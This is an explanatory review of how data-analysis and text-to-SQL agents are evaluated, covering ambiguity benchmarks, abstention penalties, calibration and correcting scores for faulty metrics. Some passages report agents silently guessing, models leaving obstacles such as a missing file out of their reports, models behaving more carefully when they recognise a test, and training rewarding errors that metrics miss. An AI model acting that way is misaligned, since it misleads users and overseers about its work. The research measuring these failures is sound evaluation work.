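*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) plants ambiguity instead of errors. It alters 51 tasks in which an agent must build a model that predicts one column of a table. In one task, the agent originally had to predict the number of bicycles hired, in a column called `count`. The altered version renames this column `val_1`, adds an invented column, `val_2`, with the same values in a different order, and tells the agent only to "predict value". The agent cannot tell from the data which column the user wants.

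Five models attempted each task in its clear version, its ambiguous version, and an ambiguous version in which they could first ask one question. Another language model answered the question truthfully. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Wrong column, no question | Wrong column, one question | Score: clear | Score: ambiguous | Score: one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
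| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

An agent that chose at random between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about half the time, so the first column of figures is roughly what guessing would produce. More worryingly, the agents hardly ever said they had guessed. At most 4% of any model's final answers flagged the choice in a way that would let the user change it, even though some agents had acknowledged the ambiguity while working.

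A second set of 61 tasks specifies what to predict but not how the user will score the predictions. An agent may then submit yes-or-no answers where the user needs probabilities. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of runs optimised for the wrong measure. Another 8% to 49% submitted a nearly empty answer, such as the same prediction for every row. Stoisser and colleagues count both as silent failures, but ambiguity probably isn't the main cause of the second kind. When GPT-5.4 Nano could ask a question, its share of nearly empty answers fell only from 49% to 46%.

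Stoisser and colleagues also let the agent ask questions on the clear tasks, where it didn't need to. One prompt encouraged questions and another discouraged them. The encouraging prompt led to many pointless questions, often about style or facts already in the task. With the discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94% of the ambiguous tasks in the first set and on none of the clear ones. On the second set, the same prompt reduced the share of ambiguous tasks that drew a question to 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to zero for both GPT models. No combination of model and prompt worked well on both sets.

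### Obstacles that the agent leaves out of its report

An agent may also notice a problem and not tell the user. If the shop's advertising file for 2022 is missing, the agent could calculate the return on advertising from the other three years and present it as the figure for all four. The calculation would be correct for the data it had, but the manager could not tell that a year was missing.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A more capable model can therefore be worse at reporting problems, and a user who runs it without those instructions may see more silent errors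 of this kind.

### Clean controls and unrealistic faults

An agent that doubts every result will catch every planted fault. AgentCheck's pass counts don't penalize this, because they come only from runs with a fault. An agent passes an out-of-date scenario if it mentions that the data may be old, so an agent that added this warning to every answer could probably pass all ten of these scenarios. Researchers can detect such an agent by also running the same tasks without the fault, as clean controls, and counting needless warnings, questions and refusals. *DMAIC-Bench* and Ambig-DS do this. ToxicBench measures accuracy on clean runs, which shows whether checking makes answers worse, but it would still count a right answer with a needless warning as a success.

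The proportion of faulty results in a test also affects how reliable an agent's warnings appear. Suppose an agent warns about 90% of faulty results and 10% of good ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, nine out of ten warnings are justified. If only one result in a hundred is faulty in real use, 10,000 results produce 90 justified warnings and 990 false alarms. Only one warning in twelve would then be justified, and users would soon ignore them. Researchers should therefore report the two rates separately, so that developers can work out how many warnings would be justified at their own rate of faults.

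Planted faults can also be easier to find than real ones. An agent can check a ToxicBench result by reading a dozen rows, while a company's revenue may depend on millions of rows in several systems. The tests may be too hard in other ways, since few real tables have two columns called `val_1` and `val_2` with no description. Stoisser and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of how often agents misread real tasks.

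A model may recognise an artificial task as a test and behave more carefully than it would on real work, in which case its score on planted faults would overstate how well it notices faults in practice. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Developers could reduce the problem by replaying real work with one altered response, as AgentCheck allows, instead of using invented tasks.

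Most planted faults are in a tool's output or the user's request, but the agents themselves made most of the silent errors that Yan and colleagues counted, such as a faulty join or the wrong choice of rows. An agent could therefore notice every swapped label and still make a mistake of its own, such as forgetting to exclude cancelled orders.

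## Scoring confidence and abstention

A system abstains when it gives no answer, or asks for clarification, instead of guessing. Under plain accuracy, an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, so a developer who wants a higher accuracy score has no reason to let a system abstain, even on questions where it is right only one time in twenty.

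### Coverage, error rate and penalties

Suppose a test has 100 answerable questions. System X answers all of them and gets 80 right. System Y answers 70 and gets 66 right. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. X has 100% coverage and 20% selective risk, while Y has 70% coverage and a selective risk of 4/70, or about 5.7%.

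Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, combine the two in a single score, with a penalty c for wrong answers:

| | Right query | Wrong query | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | −c | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | impossible | −c | 1 |

The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. For X and Y it gives:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 | 66 |
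| Score at c = 1 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 66 − 4 = 62 |
| Score at c = 10 | 80 − 200 = −120 | 66 − 40 = 26 |

Let p be the probability that an answer is right. On an answerable question, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns 0. A system should therefore answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

This threshold is 50% at c = 1 and 91% at c = 10. If Y is the same model as X with the option to abstain, then of the 30 questions Y skipped, X got 14 right and 16 wrong. X's accuracy on those questions was therefore 47%, just below the threshold at c = 1, so Y scores slightly better there.

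If a question has probability u of being unanswerable, abstaining earns u on average and the threshold for answering rises to (c + u) / (1 + c). Even at c = 0, a system should abstain when the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the system's query is to be right.

### Scores under a penalty

Half of TrustSQL's test questions are unanswerable, so a system that abstains on everything scores 50 at any c. Lee and colleagues tested 14 methods, based on models such as T5 and GPT-3.5, on four datasets. One method used GPT-4o to filter out unanswerable questions and GPT-3.5 to write the queries. On the flight questions in ATIS, it scored 88.9 at c = 0 but −2.5 at c = 10. A simpler method, which abstained unless five sampled queries agreed, scored 66.2 at c = 0 and 41.0 at c = 10. Only two of the 56 scores at c = 10 were above 50, and one of those came from a system that wrote a single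 query and abstained on all the remaining questions.

The EHRSQL 2024 shared task, a competition on questions about hospital records, used the same formula with c = 10 as its main setting. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of eight teams on 1,167 questions, a fifth of them unanswerable. The winning team scored 88.2 at c = 0 and 81.3 at c = 10, which implies eight wrong answers. The last-place team gave about 849 wrong answers and scored −713 at c = 10.

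Both benchmarks also report a score with the penalty c equal to the number of test questions. At that penalty, the winning team's eight mistakes brought its score down to −712, and all eight teams scored lower than a system that abstains on every question.

### Detecting unanswerable questions

*Query Carefully* tested whether Llama 3.3 could recognise 80 unanswerable questions about a cancer database, ten in each of eight categories. The model recognised 37% of them when given only rules about when to refuse, and nearly 80% when given examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions. Because the schema lists columns but not values, the model recognised almost every question that needed a column the database doesn't have, but only half of those that needed a value it doesn't contain, such as one about cancer tissue from Mars. When several columns could fit the question, the model usually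 picked one, and it recognised only three of those ten questions as unanswerable. The unanswerable examples for each test came from the other 79 questions, so the model might do worse on kinds of question not covered by the examples.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, ran a much larger test on newer models. They took 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD and made a flawed version of each, for instance by making it ambiguous or contradictory, or by removing a column it needs. Sixteen models received both versions under three prompts. The first gave no warning, the second said that the question might contain errors, and the third said that it did contain a flaw, which was false for the originals. Each cell shows the share of flawed questions in which the model noticed the flaw, then the share of originals for which it wrote a query:

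| Model | No warning | Might contain errors | Does contain a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% / 98% | 67% / 97% | 85% / 79% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 42% / 100% | 72% / 96% | 93% / 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27% / 100% | 71% / 99.5% | 92% / 94% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32% / 99% | 72% / 74% | 97% / 0.4% |

Without a warning, the models detected 32% of the flaws on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate. The mild warning helped a lot and had little downside for most models. The third prompt mainly measures how easily a false statement influences a model's response. Lin and colleagues treat every original question as valid, but audits have found many ambiguous questions in BIRD, so a few of the refusals were probably justified.

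A system can also decide whether to answer before it writes any SQL. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations as the model reads the question and schema. With two 8-billion-parameter models, the classifier reached average F1 scores of 88.5% and 88.8% across four datasets and added about two milliseconds of processing time. Ren, Hu and colleagues trained and tested it separately on each dataset, and one of the four is a reading-comprehension test, so these figures don't show how well it would work on an unfamiliar database. The classifier also needs access to the activations, which companies that sell models through an API rarely provide.

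A system can handle an ambiguous question by asking the user or by answering every reading. Asking doesn't always help, because models in *ABISS* (2026) often wrote a wrong query even after a simulated user gave them useful information. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, studied requests that leave a calculation open, such as whether to count rows or distinct customers. Four models could usually compute either reading when asked for it, but they returned both in only 15% to 58% of the tests where they could compute both. Xu and colleagues' method raised the share of open requests answered under every reading by 29 to 63 percentage points over the single answer that commercial assistants give. TrustSQL leaves out ambiguous questions, so its score gives no credit for either approach.

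### Calibration

To apply the threshold c / (1 + c), a system needs an estimate of p. The estimate is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) · | share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

If a model reports 95% confidence in all its queries and 45% are right, its ECE is 0.50.

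A calibrated score can still be useless for abstention. If a system is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer, its ECE is zero, but the score doesn't help it choose which questions to skip. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the ranking measure that Richardson used to compare judges.

### Where confidence comes from

Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, compared several sources of confidence. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, with execution accuracy as the standard of correctness:

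| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Share of sampled queries with the same result | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Average probability of all tokens | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Average probability of the tokens that matter in SQL | 0.83 | 0.10 |

**Stated confidence** was little better than guessing at ranking right answers above wrong ones on BIRD, and it was far too high, but newer models rank better. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, asked GPT-5.1 in a separate step how likely its answers were to be right. Its estimates reached an AUROC of 0.81 on Spider and 0.69 to 0.72 on BIRD, but they were still poor as probabilities. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.076 on Spider, which is worse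 than the 0.069 they would have scored by giving every answer the average accuracy as its confidence.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it writes. The last method in the table ignores formatting and optional keywords, and adds up the probabilities of equivalent forms such as `!=` and `<>`, so that a harmless choice of style is not mistaken for uncertainty. A missing condition is harder to detect this way. In query A, the model could assign a high probability to every word it wrote, and the only sign of uncertainty might be a lower probability for ending the query where it could have written `AND`.

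**Agreement** requires several samples, but it works with any model. Richardson's results for it were lower, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.68 depending on whether the samples had to match in text, structure or results. Average token log-probability reached 0.67. GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries in both studies, so the differences come from the questions and details of the method. A developer can't assume that a published AUROC will hold for another system.

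**Trained error detectors** learn from queries already labelled right or wrong. Richardson trained several on 6,400 queries. They scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on new ones, where GPT-4o used as a judge scored 0.71. A detector can still be the better choice for a company that always queries the same databases. With a target error rate of 20%, a cheap detector answered 21% of the questions, while the judge answered 9% and a system based on agreement answered 1%.

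Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. A developer can use a few hundred labelled answers to fit a curve from the raw score to the observed share of right answers. Richardson did this for the combined GPT-4o and Claude judges and reached an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.32 and 0.21 for the judges' raw scores. Rescaling a single score doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't improve a score that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

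### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among answered questions as a system lowers its confidence threshold and answers more of them. Venkat and Anjali sampled five answers per question from GPT-5.1 and counted how many matched the one shown to the user. Their counts give three points on the curve for each benchmark, and the penalty scores follow from the same counts:

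| Answer if | Coverage | Error rate | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider: always | 100% | 7.4% | 85 | 18 |
| Spider: at least 3 of 5 agree | 94% | 5.1% | 84 | 41 |
| Spider: at least 4 of 5 agree | 90% | 4.5% | 82 | 46 |
| BIRD: always | 100% | 17.5% | 65 | −92 |
| BIRD: at least 3 of 5 agree | 85% | 11.8% | 65 | −25 |
| BIRD: at least 4 of 5 agree | 76% | 9.9% | 61 | −7 |

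At c = 1, abstaining never helps, because even the answers with the least agreement were right slightly more than half the time. At c = 10, abstaining helps a lot, but on BIRD the system would do better still by abstaining on everything, because answers with at least four matching samples were right 90.1% of the time, just below the 90.9% threshold.

Adding checks to an agreement score can make it worse. Venkat and Anjali's company combined agreement with checks on tables, joins and unsupported claims. On Spider, the combined score withheld 55% of wrong answers but also 49% of right ones, while agreement alone withheld 36% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones. Most of the loss came from a check that gave zero whenever the model's commentary contained an unsupported claim, though such claims had little to do with whether the answer was right. The combined score caught every planted missing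 table and bad join, but withheld only 44% of the model's own wrong answers on BIRD.

### When the samples share a mistake

Of the 73 wrong answers on Spider, 40 had at least four matching samples. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. The model tends to repeat its mistake each time it answers the same question. Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with a user who asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. In every sample, the model would reasonably count the rows that name the state, which gives 2, but the right answer is 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago.

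Richardson found that agreement among samples was least useful on simple questions, where the samples often all agreed on a wrong answer. Samples have more ways to differ on harder queries, which makes mistakes easier to see.

Different models also make the same mistakes. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) analysed four agents that had each judged whether 2,737 security warnings about code were genuine. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if each had erred independently at its own rate.

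Some of those 574 labels are doubtful. Almost half of the warnings came from a single project, where the benchmark labels most warnings as false alarms although the code the agents cited looks exploitable. Without that project, the agents were all wrong on 309 warnings, against about 65 expected. Some warnings are probably hard for every model, which is enough to make agreement misleading. The task also has only two possible verdicts, so any two agents that are wrong must agree. Agreement is more informative in text-to-SQL, where wrong queries can return many different results.

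A second model still helps identify wrong answers. Venkat and Anjali asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 each Spider question once. It disagreed with GPT-5.1 on 28% of the answers, and GPT-5.1 was right on 81% of those, compared with 93% overall. Using this disagreement to break ties raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty c should be the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a right answer saves the shop's manager 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 100 minutes on average, c is 10. The average harm depends on how often users notice a mistake, so c should be higher for a system whose mistakes usually go unnoticed.

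Abstaining can also do harm, which the formula sets at zero. If the manager loses 20 minutes waiting for an analyst whenever the system abstains, the loss is twice the benefit of a right answer, and the threshold falls from 91% to (10 − 2) / 11, or 73%.

Setting c to the number of test questions has no such justification. It requires 99% confidence to answer on a test of 100 questions and 99.9% on EHRSQL's 1,167, although a mistake does the same harm in both. The share of unanswerable questions also matters because it determines the score a system gets by always abstaining. *Query Carefully* cites a study of a commercial product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic, closer to EHRSQL's mix than to TrustSQL's.

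No single penalty c suits every user. Benchmarks could instead publish how many questions each system answered correctly, answered wrongly and skipped, with separate counts for answerable and unanswerable questions. Anyone could then calculate the score using the penalty that suits them.

### Confidence learned from a faulty metric

On the shop's original four rows, execution accuracy labels query A as correct. A detector trained on such labels would learn to treat a revenue query without a status filter as correct. It could be perfectly calibrated to the metric, with 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 passing, and still overestimate how likely those answers are to answer the question.

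A detector trained on labels that wrongly reject answers would make the opposite mistake and learn to doubt reasonable answers. On BIRD questions that can be read in two ways with different results, Xu and colleagues found that more than two in five of the answers marked wrong are right under the other reading.

The choice of labels can even change which source of confidence looks best. When GPT-5.4 labelled the Spider answers, GPT-5.1's own confidence estimates ranked them better than agreement did (0.81 to 0.75), but agreement was ahead when execution accuracy was the label (0.64 to 0.61). GPT-5.4's labels are also uncertain, since a second version of the labelling procedure raised measured accuracy on the same BIRD answers from 72.9% to 82.6%.

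A penalty also magnifies mistakes in the metric. TrustSQL and EHRSQL both use execution accuracy, and each correct answer it wrongly rejects lowers the score by 1 + c, because the answer loses its point and incurs the penalty. If the metric wrongly rejected three of system Y's 66 right answers, its accuracy would fall by 3 points, but its score at c = 10 would fall from 26 to −7. Checking whether answers clear a 91% threshold therefore requires much more accurate labels than BIRD's original references.

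## Correcting a reported score for the metric's own errors

A developer can estimate a system's true success rate from a faulty metric if they check by hand how often the metric accepts wrong code and how often it rejects correct code. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases and gives some false positives.

### From the reported score to the true rate

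Let s be the share of outputs that are right and q the share that pass. If the metric passes right outputs with probability a and wrong outputs with probability b, then

q = s · a + (1 − s) · b

Solving for s gives

s = (q − b) / (a − b)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two authors who published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to scores from model judges, but the algebra is the same for any metric that passes or fails each output. Suppose two metrics both report a score of 70%:

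| | a | b | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient metric | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.80 = 69% |
| Strict metric | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.75 = 87% |

The lenient metric's errors almost cancel out, while the strict metric's score is 17 points too low.

The direction of the error also depends on how good the system is. A score is exactly right when s = b / (b + 1 − a), which is 75% for the lenient metric and 20% for the strict one. It is too high for systems below that point and too low for systems above it, so a benchmark can go from overstating models' performance to understating it as they improve. The metric also multiplies the true difference between two systems by a − b, so the lenient metric reports a 10-point gap as 8 points.

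### Estimating a and b by hand

To estimate a and b, checkers judge a random sample of outputs against the question, without seeing the metric's verdict. (*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the verdict on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict.) Suppose the lenient metric passes 700 of 1,000 outputs, and the checkers read 200 of the 1,000. They judge 140 right, of which the metric passed 133, and 60 wrong, of which it passed 9. So a is 133/140 = 0.95 and b is 9/60 = 0.15.

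The uncertainty comes from the score itself and from both estimates. With n scored outputs, and m₁ right and m₀ wrong outputs in the sample, the approximate variance of s is

[ q(1 − q)/n + s² · a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − s)² · b(1 − b)/m₀ ] / (a − b)²

Here the standard error is 3.0 points, so the 95% interval is 63–75%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend small adjustments for limited samples, which widen the interval to 62–75%.

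The checkers could also ignore the metric and report that 140 of the 200 outputs, or 70%, were right. The interval for that estimate is 64% to 76%, almost as narrow as the corrected score's. The correction therefore adds little if a team has only one system to score. It saves more work if the team can reuse a and b for later scores, but reusing them is often unsafe.

Checkers often sample passes and failures separately, as Kim and colleagues did for FLEX, and then have to weight the results by the system's pass and failure rates. Of 100 passing queries 79 were right, and of 100 failing ones 17 were. Without weighting, these counts give a, the share of right queries that pass, as 79/96 = 0.82. For a system that passes 70% of questions, the weighted figure is 0.92.

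Errors also come in clusters, since one misread column can cause wrong results on every question about a database, so the interval should come from resampling whole databases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resamples whole scientific papers and redraws the classifier's error rates 10,000 times.

### When the correction fails

If a − b is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in q, a and b. This can happen even with a judge that accepts most right answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight accepted 93% of right answers to a set of mathematics problems, but also 51% of wrong ones.

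The formula can return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one of its error rates for film recommendations from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When a check passes everything, q is 1 and the formula gives a true rate of at least 100%, whatever a and b are.

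Correcting one model's score with another model's rates can make a comparison worse. Suppose system X is right 70% of the time but writes in an unfamiliar style, so the metric accepts only 80% of its correct outputs (a = 0.80) and 5% of its wrong ones (b = 0.05). System Y is right 65% of the time and writes in the annotators' style (a = 0.95, b = 0.15). X scores 57.5% and Y scores 67%. Correcting both scores with Y's rates gives Y its true 65% but lowers X to 53%, which widens Y's lead from 9.5 points to 12 even though X is the better system.

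This happens with real judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge's a − b was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting the biology scores with the same rates for both models put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring a − b separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

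### Three denominators

Papers use "false positive rate" for three different quantities. Suppose 700 of 1,000 outputs are right, and the lenient metric passes 665 of them along with 45 of the 300 wrong ones. The 45 false acceptances are

- 4.5% of all outputs, which is how much they add to the score;
- 6.3% of the 710 passing outputs, which is the chance that a passing output is wrong;
- 15% of the wrong outputs, which is b.

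The correction formula uses b, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Confusing b with the share of passing programs that are wrong can reverse a conclusion. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests, ran them on the extended tests, and found that weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. Iyengar, using the same benchmark, found that b rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings hold because a weak model writes many wrong programs, most of them obviously wrong, while a strong model writes few, but those are nearly right and pass more easily. A value of b measured on an older model is therefore probably too low for a newer, stronger one.

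The next table converts the main estimates to all three denominators, in percent. Most of these studies retested only outputs that had passed, so they could not measure *a*. For those studies, *b* is calculated as if every failing output was wrong.

| Outputs | What shows that a pass is wrong | Of all outputs | Of passes | Of wrong outputs (b) | Right outputs that pass (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
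| Spider, 21 older systems (Zhong and colleagues) | Test suite | 6.5 | | | |
| Spider, Claude (Rai and colleagues) | Test suite | 12.0 | 15 | 38 | |
| BIRD, DAIL-SQL (Ascoli and colleagues) | Not equivalent under the schema's rules | 17.4 | 35 | 26 | |
| BIRD, CSC-32B (Klopfenstein and colleagues) | Counterexample database | 13.5 | 19 | 32 | |
| BIRD, 16 systems (Jin and colleagues) | Corrected questions and references | 8.0 | 13 | 27 | 77 |
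| BIRD, two systems, half of outputs passing (Kim and colleagues) | Three experts | 10.5 | 21 | 20 | 82 |
| Spider and BIRD, selected outputs (Pei and colleagues) | Two experts | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| HumanEval, ChatGPT (Liu, Xia and colleagues) | More tests | 9.8 | 13 | 27 | |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 (Liu, Xia and colleagues) | More tests | 12.2 | 14 | 51 | |
| SWE-bench Verified, three agents (Wang, Pradel and Liu) | Differing behaviour, partly checked by hand | 6.4 | 11 | 13 | |
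| SWE-bench Verified, 30 agents (Yu, Cao and colleagues) | More tests | 14.6 | 20 | 36 | |

In most rows, between a tenth and a fifth of the outputs that pass are wrong by the study's own standard. These false acceptances often make up a quarter or more of all wrong outputs. On HumanEval, ChatGPT and GPT-4 have almost the same share of wrong passes, but b, the share of wrong outputs that pass, is nearly twice as high for GPT-4.

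The studies disagree most about a, which ranges from 40% to 82%. Pei and colleagues' figure can't be typical, because their rates would correct GPT-5's score of 55.7% on BIRD Mini-Dev to 141%. Their set evidently contains far too many disputed failures, since only 30% of its outputs pass, while the systems that wrote its BIRD queries pass more than half of that benchmark. The 77% from Jin and colleagues' study is probably closer to typical, but it comes from 100 questions, and the systems wrote new answers after the corrections.

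### How many SpotIt separations are real errors

SpotIt found counterexamples showing that 207 of CSC-32B's 1,094 passing queries (18.9%) were not equivalent to their references. In the hand-read sample of 50, the model's query was wrong in 13 (26%). At that rate, about 54 of the 207 would be wrong, or 4.9% of all passing queries.

A sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error. The 95% interval for 13 out of 50 is about 16% to 40%, which means 33 to 82 wrong queries, or 3.0% to 7.5% of passes. Counting the five ambiguous questions as errors would raise the central estimate to 6.8% of passes.

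On this evidence, false acceptances account for about 3.5 points of CSC-32B's official score of 71.3%. Removing them leaves about 68%, far above its SpotIt score of 57.8%. The true rate may be higher, because the official test also rejected some correct queries, which nobody has counted.

However, 4.9% is probably too low an estimate of the share of passes that are wrong. It counts only queries that SpotIt distinguished from the reference, and no one checked the other 887 by hand. SpotIt could not encode about 5% of the original pairs. More importantly, a query that repeats the annotator's mistake is equivalent to the reference, so no counterexample exists. If even one in twenty of the 887 were wrong, the share of wrong passes would nearly double, to 9%.

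### Retrying until something passes

Many systems generate several outputs and keep one that passes a check. Suppose each attempt is right and passes with probability p, and is wrong but passes with probability w. The first output to pass is then right with probability

p / (p + w)

With p = 0.2 and w = 0.1, this is 67%. The number of attempts changes only how often the system finds something that passes. Iyengar gives the exact chance of ending up with a right output after at most N attempts:

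p / (p + w) · [ 1 − (1 − p − w)ᴺ ]

| Attempts allowed | Something passes | Right | Wrong but passing | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Retrying more than triples both the number of right answers and the number of silent errors, and it eliminates the visible failures. If the benchmark used the same tests as the system, the score would be 100%.

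Stroebl and colleagues were the first to study this limit closely for generated code. Because of this limit, a weak model can't always match a stronger one by making more attempts. A model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt beats the one in the table, even if the weaker model has unlimited attempts. On HumanEval, several models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

In practice, the share of wrong passes also grows with the number of attempts, because questions differ in difficulty. Let p be the chance that an attempt gives a correct output that passes, and w the chance that it gives a wrong output that passes. Suppose half the questions are easy (p = 0.8, w = 0.02) and half are hard (p = 0.02, w = 0.08). After one attempt, 11% of passing outputs are wrong. With no limit on attempts, 41% are wrong, because every hard question eventually gets a passing output, and that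 output is usually wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect by awarding one point for a correct program and deducting a penalty for a wrong one that passed, much like TrustSQL's score. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

Repeating the check raises the ceiling only if it reduces acceptance of wrong outputs relative to right ones. Iyengar compared one judge call with a majority vote of nine calls. On the mathematics problems, nine calls didn't help, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by only 3%. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls helped by cutting acceptance of wrong answers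 by a quarter.

Text-to-SQL systems also select among candidates. *R³-SQL* (Han, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) generates 32 queries per question, groups those that return the same result and ranks the groups. If a model judges none of the 32 correct, the system generates 1,024 more. It reaches 75.0% execution accuracy on BIRD's development set. A perfect selector could reach 84.6%, but execution accuracy also determines that ceiling, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a query that matches the reference by luck. On the shop's four rows, query A would be in the same group as a correct query. Han and colleagues expect their ranker to choose the correct one, but execution accuracy can't show whether it does.

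### Training on a faulty metric

Selection also shapes training data, because developers commonly generate many solutions, keep those that pass and train on them. In the first example above, a third of the kept solutions would be wrong. If the developer requires one solution for every question, most of the wrong solutions will come from the hard questions. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that a weak model with imperfect tests may therefore be unable to produce data good enough to train a strong model, but they didn't test this.

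Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In the simplest case, training makes passing outputs more common without changing the ratio of right to wrong among them. The model that started with p = 0.2 and w = 0.1 ends at 67% right and 33% silently wrong, as if it had retried without limit. Before training, 10 of every 80 wrong outputs passed, so b was 12.5%, but after training every wrong output passes, so b is 100%. Correcting the new score of 100% with the old b would still give 100%.

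Real training can turn out better if the model learns methods that work on other questions, or worse if mistakes that pass are easier to learn. Rai and colleagues' small experiment found both, depending on how hard the prompts were. The harm from faulty references seems clearer, since training on corrected BIRD questions raised accuracy in the ReViSQL project.

Developers who train a model against a metric need to hand-check a new sample of its outputs afterwards, including outputs that pass. Training rewards the model for mistakes that the metric misses, and the old sample shows only the mistakes the model made before training.
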